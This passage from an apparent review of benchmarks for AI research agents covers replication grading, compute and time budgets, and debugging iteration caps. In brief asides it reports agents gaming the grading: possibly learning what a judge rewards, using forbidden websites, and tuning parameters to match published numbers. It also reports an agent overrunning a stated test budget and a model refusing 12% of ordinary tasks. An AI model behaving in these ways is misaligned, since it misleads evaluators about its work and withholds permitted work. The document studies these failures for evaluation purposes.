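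Writing each rubric also took several weeks of work with one of the paper's authors. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, generates rubrics automatically and reports that the resulting judge has low noise and agrees with human assessments. Hughes used the judge's grades as the reward for training Faraday, a fairly small model that then outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks held out of its training. If the same judge graded those tasks, part of the gain may come from Faraday learning what that judge scores highly.

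### PaperBench scores in 2026

By August 2026, published PaperBench scores had passed 90%. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, listed five models in the model card for its Qwen3.8 release:

| Model | PaperBench score, Code-Dev version |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

These scores are not comparable with the 21.0% from 2025. According to a footnote in the model card, Qwen used Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench in which nobody runs the submission and the judge grades only the Code Development leaves. The agent in the pruning example would score 100% on it. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, so agents have become much better at writing the code for an experiment. The judge has also changed, from o3-mini to Claude Opus 4.6. A judge that wrongly failed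 17% of the satisfied leaves and wrongly passed 17% of the unsatisfied ones could not give an average above 83%, so the newer judge must be either more accurate or more lenient.

Code-Dev scores predict full scores poorly. Among o1's attempts, the correlation between the two was only 0.48. The line Starace and colleagues fitted to those attempts predicts a full score of 47% for a Code-Dev score of 93%. But that is a long extrapolation from one old model, and a 2026 agent is probably much better at getting its code to run, so only a full evaluation could determine its full score.

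### Separate grades for each stage

Evaluators can report a separate score for each stage of the work, because a single average can hide a missing experiment. EXP-Bench (Kon et al., 2025) has 461 tasks from 51 machine-learning papers. The agent receives a research question and some starting code, and is graded separately on its experimental design, implementation and conclusion. Agents at the time sometimes scored 20% to 35% on a single part, but they got a complete, working experiment right in only 0.5% of cases.

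The same pattern appears with much stronger agents in *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026), which follows PaperBench's approach but comes from a different team, at the company UniPat AI and Peking University. Its 93 tasks extend the approach beyond machine learning to antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics, and the agent has to work in those fields' specialist software. Wu, Tu and colleagues call this reproduction, but the tasks are replication because the agent builds the experiment itself. They distinguish their tasks from earlier scientific benchmarks that test only part of the work, such as ScienceAgentBench, a 2024 set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The best agent at the time solved about a third of that set.

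In a typical task, the agent simulates light reflecting from a layered grating and must show at which wavelengths the grating resonates. It has seven hours, the median limit for the benchmark. The agent submits a package of code. The evaluators then delete every output file, restore the package in a fresh environment and run it without internet access. Only files that this run produces count as evidence. This task's instructions also forbid the agent from filling in a missing resonance with the paper's value.

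The rubrics have a median of 38 leaves, which Wu and colleagues divide into modelling, execution and validation. Modelling covers the choice of assumptions and parameters, and validation covers whether the numbers support the paper's claim. A task counts as fully replicated if its score is above 90%. If a rubric had 38 equally weighted leaves, an agent that failed four would miss that mark.

| Agent | Average score | Fully replicated | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
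|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 49.2% | 7 of 93 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 in Claude Code | 27.5% | 2 of 93 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

None of the ten agents fully replicated the result in any of the 71 tasks. Average results by field ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on materials science. Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did those in its place.

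In one of the antenna tasks, the agent has to simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5%. Its simulation ran and gave acceptable values for several secondary properties, such as how well the elements are isolated from one another. But it missed the required values for how much of the signal the antenna reflects, which were central to the paper's claim. Its code also listed one critical length as a reference value but never used it in the antenna model. Across all agents, 304 submissions scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, and only 53 of those counted as full replications.

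One weakness of the grading is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten agents, also judges the leaves that need scientific interpretation. Fixed checks handle things like units and tolerances. Wu and colleagues tested the grading with deliberately corrupted submissions, and two outside experts reviewed each task, but the team doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people. Moderate judging errors would be unlikely to produce the large gap between execution and validation, but they could produce the one-point gap between the top two agents.

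### Answers the agent already knows

As with the Kaggle competitions, a model may remember the answer from its training. Code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online, and every model in Qwen's table came out after Starace and colleagues warned of this in 2025. Agents can also look the answer up. In 10 of the 646 runs in the original study, the agent used a forbidden website, and the team set those scores to zero.

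A subtler problem is that the agent can tune its experiment to match the published result. PaperBenchX shows the agent the paper's numbers and hides only the tolerances. If the paper doesn't state the thickness of a layer, the agent can try values until the simulated resonance matches the published one, then submit the value that worked. The evaluators' second run will confirm the result because the simulation is real, but the match no longer provides independent support for the paper's claim. Kim and colleagues avoid this in AutoExperiment by deleting the numbers from the paper, which is easy and would work for many other benchmarks. However, this wouldn't reveal an agent that shrinks an experiment to fit its budget without reporting it.

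Papers often leave out details needed to replicate their results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild social-science results from the papers' descriptions and then traced the errors. Most came from methods that the papers had not fully specified, and fewer from agents misunderstanding or ignoring the description. A low score may therefore be due to gaps in the paper rather than mistakes by the agent. PaperBench uses clarifications from the papers' authors to fill such gaps, which makes the grading fairer but the task less like real replication, where authors may not reply.

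### Published results that are wrong

The published result may also be false, and then a careful agent will fail to match it and lose marks. Evaluators try to prevent this by choosing results that have already been checked. Kim and colleagues used only papers that others had replicated, and for PaperBenchX an expert first had to run a working version of each experiment. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but an agent that always confirms the paper is then never wrong, even though it would be useless for the main purpose of replication, which is to find out which results to believe.

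*ReplicatorBench* (2026) is an exception. It uses claims from the social and behavioural sciences that people have already tried to replicate. The agent has to find suitable data, design and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim stands. Because some of the claims failed to replicate, an agent can't do well by always answering yes. The agents in the study were fairly good at designing and running the analysis, but had trouble finding the new data it required. An agent could still remember the outcome of a well-known failed replication, so recent or unpublished attempts would make the best test cases.

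### Repairing scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair or extend scientific software, using 119 tasks from 98 code repositories across 20 fields. One task is to make a program give the same energy for two equivalent descriptions of a crystal. The tasks have no published number to match and are neither reproduction nor replication, but a bug like the one in the crystal task can corrupt every result that depends on the program.

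The agent can run a set of public tests while it works. The evaluators then run private tests, which change things like the size of the data, the order of the coordinates or the boundary conditions. Claude Opus 5, which had the best pass rate, averaged 96.6% on the public tests but passed all the private tests on only 47.9% of tasks. Part of that gap arises because a single failed private test fails the whole task. The model's average on the private tests was 75.1%, and the 21.5-point difference between the two averages is a fair measure of how much the public tests overstate the quality of a repair.

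Xu and colleagues sorted 58 of Opus 5's failures by cause. In 24 cases the agent's science was wrong or incomplete, and in 21 it fixed one part of the program without making the rest consistent. In another 11, the repair worked for the example in the task but not for other cases governed by the same principle. In the other two, it fixed only the visible symptom.

The team also tested whether scientific hints help, such as equations or an expert's diagnosis, using 91 tasks from which they could remove the hints. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33 tasks without hints and 29 with them, while DeepSeek-V4-flash passed 15 without and 21 with. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may benefit more, but the evidence for this is thin. With hints, GPT-5.6 Sol passed eight tasks it had failed without them and failed twelve it had passed. DeepSeek-V4-flash gained nine tasks and lost three. If hints made no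 difference, splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 50% and 15% of the time, respectively.

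## Setting limits on compute and running time

All the evaluations described so far limit the agent's running time, some to an hour or less and others to a day. These limits keep testing affordable, but they also affect the scores, and the ranking of two agents can reverse when the evaluator allows more time.

### What an evaluator can limit

An evaluator can limit an agent's time, hardware, spending, number of actions, or number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Each limit suits a different sort of agent.

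| Limit | What uses it up | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Generating text, running code, waiting for the model's provider | Fast models and short experiments |
| Hardware | Memory, processor cores, graphics cards | Small models and efficient code |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads or writes | Short conversations, however long the code runs |
| Money | Tokens at the provider's price, sometimes computing time too | Cheap models |
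| Actions | Tool calls or messages | Agents that pack a lot of work into each call |

A limit on wall-clock time is closest to what most users care about, but it mixes the speed of the model with the speed of the code. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, running code took 54% to 73% of the time in a typical run, depending on the model, and generating text took the rest. Delays at the model's provider also count, so an agent can score lower just because the provider was busy.

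A time limit is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies the hardware, and faulty hardware settings can make an agent fail even when its work is sound. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The task was to build an image-recognition program, but the agent could see more processor cores than the memory could support, so a build that used all of them ran out of memory. After the company Z.ai fixed this and other faults in the tasks' environments, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%.

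A token limit doesn't restrict how long code runs. An agent can start a ten-hour training run with a one-line command and use no tokens while it waits. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore limited time instead. Evaluators who limit tokens have to decide whether to count the ones the model reads. On Wiedmann and colleagues' galaxy task, the smallest model read 64 tokens for every one it wrote, because the harness resent the whole conversation at each step. The average run involved reading about 916,000 tokens and writing 14,000. A limit on all tokens therefore mostly restricts long conversations, while a limit on written tokens restricts reasoning and code.

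How much an agent can do under a spending limit depends on which price the evaluator uses. The same study included 720 runs of the galaxy task with Claude Sonnet 5, which would have cost $337 at list price. Anthropic charged $124 because it discounts text that the model has recently read. Some spending limits exclude computing time. AutoExperiment's $1 limit, for example, did not count training runs on a graphics card.

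Limits on the number of actions count reading a file the same as training a model, and they restrict some agents more than others of the same ability. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that detect a given kind of security bug. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both running inside Claude Code, succeeded equally often, on about 38% of tasks. But in successful runs, Kimi K3 averaged 39 tool calls and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 63, so a limit of 50 calls would probably have put Kimi K3 well ahead.

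Even running time and token count can rank agents in opposite orders. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both while agents answered mathematics and science questions. On competition mathematics, a Qwen model in the OpenCode harness wrote 24.6% fewer tokens than the same model without tools, but took 49.6% longer. On graduate-level science questions, a Gemma model in the ZeroClaw harness wrote more tokens than it did without tools, but finished sooner. These tasks involve no long experiments, and the two measures could differ even more when agents train models.

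### Several limits at once

Many evaluators set more than one limit, so that an agent can't escape a token limit by training for days or a time limit by running up a huge bill. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, do this in STEMBench, a set of twelve problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Each run gets one hour, one million tokens (read and written), 200 messages and one graphics card. If $r_i(t)$ is the amount of resource $i$ that the agent has used by time $t$, and $B_i$ is the limit on it, the run stops at

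$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min\{t : r_i(t) \ge B_i \text{ for at least one } i\}$$

STEMBench also has a limit of 200 tool calls, but it never takes effect because every tool call adds messages to the conversation, and the agent always reaches the message limit first. A single command can run for at most two-thirds of the hour, which leaves the agent time to recover if a training script hangs.

Different agents can be stopped by different limits. In STEMBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 15 of 36 runs and MiMo V2.5 in 14, but Gemini 3.7 Flash in only two. A token limit would also affect some models more than others. The smallest Qwen model in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues averaged about 930,000 tokens on the galaxy task, in runs of at most 20 minutes. At that rate, it would reach STEMBench's limit of a million tokens less than halfway through the hour allowed. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged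 about 211,000 tokens on the same task, so it could work much longer before reaching the limit.

If one agent runs out of time and another runs out of tokens, the difference between their scores is hard to interpret. Evaluators can help by reporting what ended each run. Avanesyan and colleagues partly do this by reporting how often agents reached the one-hour limit, but they don't show how much the agents would have gained from a second hour.

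### When time runs out

Evaluators disagree about what to do with unfinished work. STEMBench grades whatever submission exists at the deadline, and its instructions state the limits and tell the agent to save a valid submission early. Terminal-Bench also grades unfinished work, and in an analysis by Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, counts a run as timed out even if it has already produced a valid file of predictions. CheckerBench counts a timed-out run as a failure. An agent that runs out of time while looking for small improvements therefore keeps credit for its saved work on STEMBench and Terminal-Bench but loses it on TML-bench and CheckerBench.

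Limits on compute and running time affect a large share of the results. Running out of budget was the most common cause of failure in the 4,360 failed CheckerBench runs that He and colleagues examined, accounting for 25% of them.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the average score includes runs that did not finish. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish under a short limit and, on average, close 85% of the gap to an expert's score. Under a longer limit, 80 finish and close 80% of the gap on average. The average among finished runs is five percentage points lower under the longer limit, but if unfinished runs count as zero, the average over all 100 runs rises from 51% to 64%.

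### Five settings varied together

Wiedmann and colleagues' October 2026 study shows both effects because it reports the completion rate next to the average score of the finished runs. Testing every combination of settings, called a factorial design, also shows how the settings interact. For example, it can show that more time helps one model and not another, which an evaluator can't discover by changing one setting at a time.

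| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | Task only; name of the right specialist model; how to load it; full recipe |
| Reasoning | None; written at each step and then discarded; written and kept |
| Checking | Not requested; requested; agent must also predict its score; agent must also hold back an answer it can't verify |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Backbone model | Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters |

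This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. With five runs of each on four tasks, the main experiment had 8,640 runs. (Whether five runs are enough is a question about reliability, which depends on how much the results vary.)

In three of the tasks, the agent needs a specialist model to do well. These tasks are to estimate the redshifts of 20 galaxies, which indicate their distance, from images; to decide which of 613 DNA sequences are promoters, the regions where the copying of a gene begins; and to predict how 300 RNA molecules fold. The fourth task is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The backbone model does better on these than the specialist, so the agent should answer without the specialist, but it almost never did. The team made the test sets small enough for the reference solution to run within five minutes.

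For the first three tasks, the score is the share of the gap between the backbone model alone and the specialist model that the agent closed:

$$G = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{backbone's score}}{\text{specialist's score} - \text{backbone's score}}$$

On RNA folding, the backbone scored 0 without help and the specialist scored 0.735. Agents that finished averaged 0.628, closing 85% of the gap between those two scores.

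About 81% of all runs finished. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes increased the completion rate for all three sizes of model, but it had different effects on the score:

| Backbone model | Change in *G*, all finished runs | Change in *G*, only combinations with a finished run at every limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | −0.067 | −0.045 |
| 122 billion | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| 397 billion | +0.025 | +0.036 |

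The last column is a check on whether the scores fell only because harder combinations started to finish. It removes some of that effect, and the changes keep their direction, although the middle model's change could be due to chance. Under a stricter check, which required three finished runs at every limit, the smallest model's average no longer fell (0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20), so at least part of its decline came from which runs finished.

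The published prompt does not mention a deadline. If the agents could not learn it another way, they would have worked the same way for the first five minutes whatever the limit was, and the longer limit would only have added runs that finished late. The smallest model's score would then have fallen because its late runs did worse than its early ones, not because extra time spoiled good work. This fits Wiedmann and colleagues' suggestion that a weak or poorly informed agent uses the time to continue with a bad approach until it has something to submit.

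The galaxy task results partly support this. The raw score is *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average redshift. Agents without extra information averaged −0.43 with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20. Agents that knew how to load the specialist model improved from −0.61 to −0.38. Those with the full recipe scored 0.753 at every limit, the same as the reference solution. However, the interaction between information and time was statistically clear only on the promoter task, and the interaction between model size and time was clear only on RNA folding.

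To compare the settings, the team divided the difference between a setting's best and worst average by the typical variation between repeated runs. The results show how far information outranked the time limit with the Qwen models, where time came fourth of the five settings on average, and how the order reversed with Claude Sonnet 5:

| | Promoters | Galaxies | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models: information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
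| Qwen models: time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: information | 0.52 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: time limit | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.80 |

The study does not identify the cause of the difference, but faster text generation does not explain it. Sonnet 5 took 3.6 steps per minute, compared with 6 to 7 for the Qwen models, and spent 73% of its time running code. On RNA folding, the two effects for Sonnet 5 are close, so the ranking there is less certain than on the promoter task. Still, the change is large enough to justify retesting the time limit whenever the backbone model changes.

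### People and agents with the same number of hours

The time limit can also change whether agents or people score higher. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), agents led at two hours and human experts led at eight. An agent can start its first experiment within minutes, while a person needs time to read the code, so a short limit favours the agent regardless of how well either could do in a day.

That crossover point is now out of date. Agents have become better at using long runs. The AIRA2 agent still improved between 24 and 72 hours on MLE-bench once its developers had fixed their evaluation, although scores on that benchmark often level off after 5 to 10 hours. Agents also achieve more in a short time. On seven of the twelve STEMBench problems, at least one of eight models given an hour per run averaged a higher score than a reproduction of a published expert method. Neither result involves people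 working under the same limit, so we can't tell from them when an expert would overtake a current agent, or whether one still would.

### What happens when evaluators extend the limit

Buchanan and colleagues tested how much time limits matter on Terminal-Bench. Its task writers had set the limits from their own experience, and some were too tight. At the original limits, more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different models.

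The team then gave several agents up to 32 times the original limit. Agents could stop as soon as they finished, so most did not need all of it. Few runs still timed out, except with small Qwen models, so the remaining failures were mostly for reasons other than time. Smaller open models, such as Gemma 4 31B, solved many more tasks with more time, but levelled off at a lower number than the strongest models.

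At the original time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a simple harness that comes with the benchmark. Most of that gap disappeared with longer limits. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower, but someone reading only the original scores could easily have concluded that it made the model less capable.

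Repairing faulty tasks also changed the ranking, independently of time. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks, GLM 5.1 solved eight more than before and overtook GPT 5.4, whose total hardly changed. GLM 5.1 also needed much less time to reach a high score, so readers could easily mistake its lead for an effect of the time limit.

Pinchuk tested shorter limits on tasks closer to scientific work. Ten open-weight models built prediction models for four Kaggle competitions, with 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds per run. For each model, competition and limit, the reported score is the median of five successful runs. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the score never got worse as the limit increased. If time made no difference, this would happen in about one in six combinations, or roughly seven of the 40. More time therefore probably helped in general, but in the other 17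 combinations the score got worse with at least one increase in the limit.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The agent's instructions changed with the time limit, and at 1,200 seconds they focused on XGBoost, a method that works well on tables of data. The average scores also use a scale on which the best model at each limit gets 1 and the worst gets 0. As in AIRS-Bench, a model's average can therefore rise because another model did badly.

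The raw scores changed less. In a competition on forecasting shop visits, the leading model, MiniMax-M2.1, reduced its error by 1.6% when the limit went from 240 to 600 seconds, and by another 0.4% at 1,200. In a competition on predicting which customers will leave a bank, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with a score of 0.927, and GPT OSS 120B led at 1,200 with 0.928. There were only five runs each and the instructions differed, so this change of leader is weak evidence that GPT OSS 120B makes better use of time.

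STEMBench has a small test with longer limits, on telling particle jets that come from top quarks from ordinary ones. Avanesyan and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. Each figure is the average of three runs:

| Reasoning effort | 1 hour, 1 million tokens, 200 messages | 2.5 hours, 2 million tokens, 500 messages |
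|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.84 | 0.941 |

At high effort, scores ranged from 0.652 to 0.931 under the normal limits and from 0.937 to 0.946 under the longer ones. The likely reason is that the normal limits cut off some high-effort runs, while low-effort agents stopped early on their own. But the team also changed how it connected to the model, and a fault had kept the agents in this early test from using the graphics card properly, which may have made their code slow enough to hit the limit. Avanesyan and colleagues say that the test does not isolate the effect of the budget. It also covers only one model, so it can't show whether longer limits would change the ranking.

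### Cutting off old runs

Running every agent again at several limits is expensive. A cheaper method is to take finished runs and ask what each had achieved by an earlier time. He and colleagues did this for CheckerBench, where agents had 50 minutes of working time. They counted a success at each cut-off only if the agent had finished its final version by then:

| Cut-off | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
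| 10 minutes | 7.2% |
| 30 minutes | 26.1% |
| 40 minutes | 30.1% |
| 50 minutes | 32.3% |

These figures are averages over 21 combinations of model and harness. The last ten minutes added only 2.2 points, which is good evidence that another ten would have added little for most agents. Qwen3.8-Max and HY4-Preview gained the most late in the run, so a longer limit would probably have helped them most.

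The figures are much weaker evidence of how agents would perform under a real limit of 10 or 30 minutes, which He and colleagues did not test. An agent told it has ten minutes can choose a simpler method, skip optional checks and save a draft early. An agent with 50 minutes may have a working program after 25 but keep testing it until minute 35, so it counts as a failure at the 30-minute cut-off. The method therefore probably underestimates how well agents perform when told they have less time, though it could overestimate this if time pressure leads them to submit mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

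Applying cut-offs to existing runs also cannot show the success rate falling as the time limit increases, because every success at 10 minutes still counts as a success at 30. The rate can fall when the agent is rerun under each limit, as it does in many of Pinchuk's results.

Cutting off old runs can work almost as well as rerunning them, but only if the agent never learns its time limit. It then can't plan for the limit, so the first ten minutes of a long run are just like a ten-minute run. The evaluator only has to save the agent's work at regular intervals and grade the saved copies by the usual rules. However, the evaluation no longer tests whether the agent can plan its time, which is an important skill when experiments take hours.

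### Choosing a budget and plotting the results

The agent that scores higher at one time limit may score lower at a shorter or longer one. The following procedure measures scores across enough time limits to show whether this happens.

1. **Time a solution that works.** Run it on the same hardware that the agents will use. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, their rule was to allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading need. That is a minimum, and for experiments it is usually too little. If the reference solution trains for 20 minutes, a limit of 30 minutes leaves no room for a second attempt, and an agent that has to compare five versions needs at least 100.

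2. **Do a trial with a very generous limit.** Use a few agents that differ in speed, save their work at regular intervals, and record when and why each run stops. Cut-offs applied to these runs show roughly where scores rise quickly and where they level off.

3. **Choose at least three limits, each several times longer than the last.** Examples are 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. Few runs should reach the longest one. The shorter limits cost relatively little. If every run uses all its time, adding the 30-minute and 2-hour runs to the 8-hour runs increases the total by 31%.

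4. **Run every agent again from the start at each limit.** State the limit in the prompt and keep the other instructions the same, so that a change in score can't come from different advice. Set the remaining limits high enough that agents rarely reach them. Decide in advance whether unfinished work counts.

5. **Plot the score against the limit, with one line per agent.** A logarithmic time axis keeps the short limits readable. Use raw scores or a scale that stays the same at every limit. Count unfinished runs as zero or as the baseline score, show the completion rate in a second plot, and mark the uncertainty at each point.

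6. **Plot the same runs against tokens and cost.** If one agent leads for a given number of hours and another for a given number of dollars, report both rankings. Where two lines cross, give the budget at which it happens and say which agent is ahead on each side.

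## Limiting debugging iterations

An evaluator can also cap the number of debugging iterations, or cycles of running and revising code. Recent studies have set the cap at between 5 and 200 attempts. A low cap ends runs that the agent might have rescued, but raising it lets the agent work for hours on programs it will never fix.

### What counts as an iteration

One iteration can take a second or several hours. A script with a missing bracket crashes at once, but a training script with a bad learning rate may run all night before the agent finds that the model has learned nothing. A time limit therefore allows only a few corrections in slow experiments, while an iteration cap allows the same number in fast and slow ones. Delays at the model's provider also don't count against an iteration cap. However, agents can fit more work into each iteration, for example by trying 20 learning rates in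 a single script instead of running a separate script for each.

Evaluators also differ in what they count as an iteration. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to 100 iterations on each of 80 software tasks, counting every step in which the model reasoned and used tools. The median model made no attempt to edit code in 82% of its iterations. A cap of 100 such steps can therefore allow less debugging than a cap of 25 cycles of running and revising code.

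### The caps in CodeScientist

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it recorded why its runs stopped. The system combined pairs of papers on AI agents and simulated environments to propose about 2,000 research ideas. An expert picked 50 and added brief comments, and the system made five separate attempts at each, for 250 runs in total.

In each run, the backbone model wrote a program, ran it in a sandbox and read the output. It either declared the experiment complete or revised the code and tried again. It began with a small pilot and moved to the full experiment once the pilot worked. The iteration cap covered both stages, so a quick pilot iteration counted as much as a full-scale one.

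| | Limit per run | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging iterations | 25 | 15.8 |
| Execution time in one iteration | 90 minutes | |
| Total time | 6 hours | 131 minutes |
| Total cost | $10 | $4.23 |

| Reason for stopping | Share of the 250 runs |
|---|---|
| The model declared the experiment complete | 41% |
| Iteration cap | 32% |
| Six-hour time cap | 18% |
| Program too long for the model to write out | 9% |
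| Cost cap | 0% |

At the average rate of 27 cents per iteration, 25 iterations cost less than $7, so the iteration cap nearly always took effect before the cost cap. But an experiment that used its full 90 minutes on every iteration ran out of time after four iterations.

A completed run also did not necessarily produce a discovery. The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as having produced an interesting result. Three outside researchers read the system's papers on these ideas, and a majority judged 13 to be sound and at least slightly new. A member of the team then read the code and logs for those 13 and repeated the experiments with more samples, and only six held up. Three of the other seven effects disappeared in the larger samples, and in another case the program built an elaborate graph for its agent but chose the agent's actions at random. At $4.23 per run, the six discoveries cost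 about $176 each, excluding the experts' time.

The paper dates from March 2025 and used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone model, so the 41% completion rate is weak evidence about current agents. The 9% of failures from overlong programs happened because the model could write only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and newer models can write more. *AstaBench* (2025) reports that a later version of CodeScientist with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.3 on a set of end-to-end research tasks and 64.5 on a harder set. These scores measure the quality of the work, so they can't be compared with the completion rate.

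### Would a higher cap have helped?

The 32% of runs that reached the iteration cap could mean two very different things. Suppose that every iteration has the same 4.5% chance of completing the experiment. The share of runs still unfinished after *n* iterations is then

$$(1 - 0.045)^n$$

which is 32% after 25 iterations and 10% after 50. Doubling the cap would rescue more than two-thirds of the unfinished runs. Now suppose instead that the model can never repair 32% of the programs and finishes all the others within 25 iterations. The result at 25 is the same, but doubling the cap gains nothing and doubles the cost of every hopeless run.

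Recording the iteration at which each run succeeds would help distinguish these explanations, which the total number of successes at the cap can't do. If the chance of success were a constant 4.5% per iteration, about 20 of 250 runs would succeed in iterations 21 to 25. If the remaining programs were beyond repair, successes would have stopped by then.

Runs that ended before the iteration cap lasted 11.5 iterations on average, close to the 10.7 expected if each iteration had a constant 4.5% chance of ending the run. This shows that runs ended at a fairly steady rate, but it is only weak evidence that they succeeded at a steady rate, because many ended due to the time cap or an overlong program.

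Without the six-hour time cap, some of the 18% of runs that it stopped would have succeeded and others would have reached 25 iterations, so the share reaching the iteration cap could have been between 32% and 50%. Raising the iteration cap alone might also achieve less than the example suggests, because at the average of 8.3 minutes per iteration, a run would reach the time cap at about iteration 43.

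### Diminishing returns on short programs

Several studies have recorded success by iteration on short programming problems. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python functions, with one initial attempt and five rounds of debugging. They described the effectiveness of attempt *t* with an exponential curve:

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

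Here *E*₀ is the effectiveness of the initial attempt, λ is the rate of decay, and the half-life *t*₁/₂ is the number of attempts it takes for effectiveness to halve. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33, so each attempt was about a quarter as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so each attempt was 63% as effective. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

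The curve fitted 14 of the models well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, which left nothing to fit. Each curve also uses at most six points, so it is a poor guide to performance at attempt 20.

A model's success rate can fall over repeated debugging attempts even if its ability stays the same, because it fixes the easy bugs first and the remaining programs are harder. For example, a model might start with 100 broken programs, 50 that it has a 50% chance of fixing on each attempt and 50 that it can never fix. Its success rate among the programs still broken would be 25% on the first attempt, then 17%, 10% and 6%.

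Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven newer models, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, on HumanEval and on 257 problems from a similar set called MBPP. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message, for up to four rounds of repair. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two rounds brought 76% to 95% of the gain. Adding up the HumanEval results for all seven models shows how the chance of a repair fell:

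| Repair round | Programs still failing | Repaired in this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

Repair rates also depended on the type of error. Models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong answer. The error message identifies an undefined name, but when the answer is wrong, the model has to work out which step of its reasoning failed.

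### Rationing code execution

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how much agents gain from running code. They gave three agents 200 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from public software projects, and repeated each task under five rules, for 3,000 attempts in total. The rules were a ban on running the project's code, a budget of one test run, a budget of three test runs, a general reminder that running code has a cost, and unlimited use.

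| Agent | Ban | Budget of one | Budget of three | Reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 15.5% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

For Claude Code and Codex, the ban lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half, though the reductions for Codex were much smaller.

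The two budgets are weaker evidence about caps, because the evaluators stated them in the prompt but did not enforce them. Claude Code started more than six test runs per task when its budget was one. The ban was more restrictive, because the software that the projects needed was missing and many attempts to run tests failed. When Lin and colleagues also blocked the commands for Claude Code on half of the tasks, it solved 63%, compared with 67% when use was unlimited. With 100 tasks, that gap could be chance or a real but modest benefit.

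Running tests helped so little partly because the agents' own tests missed the remaining bugs. More iterations can't help once an agent has judged its fix complete. On tasks that an agent failed both with and without running code, Lin and colleagues found that 81% of the fixes Claude Code had tested had passed at least one of its tests. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

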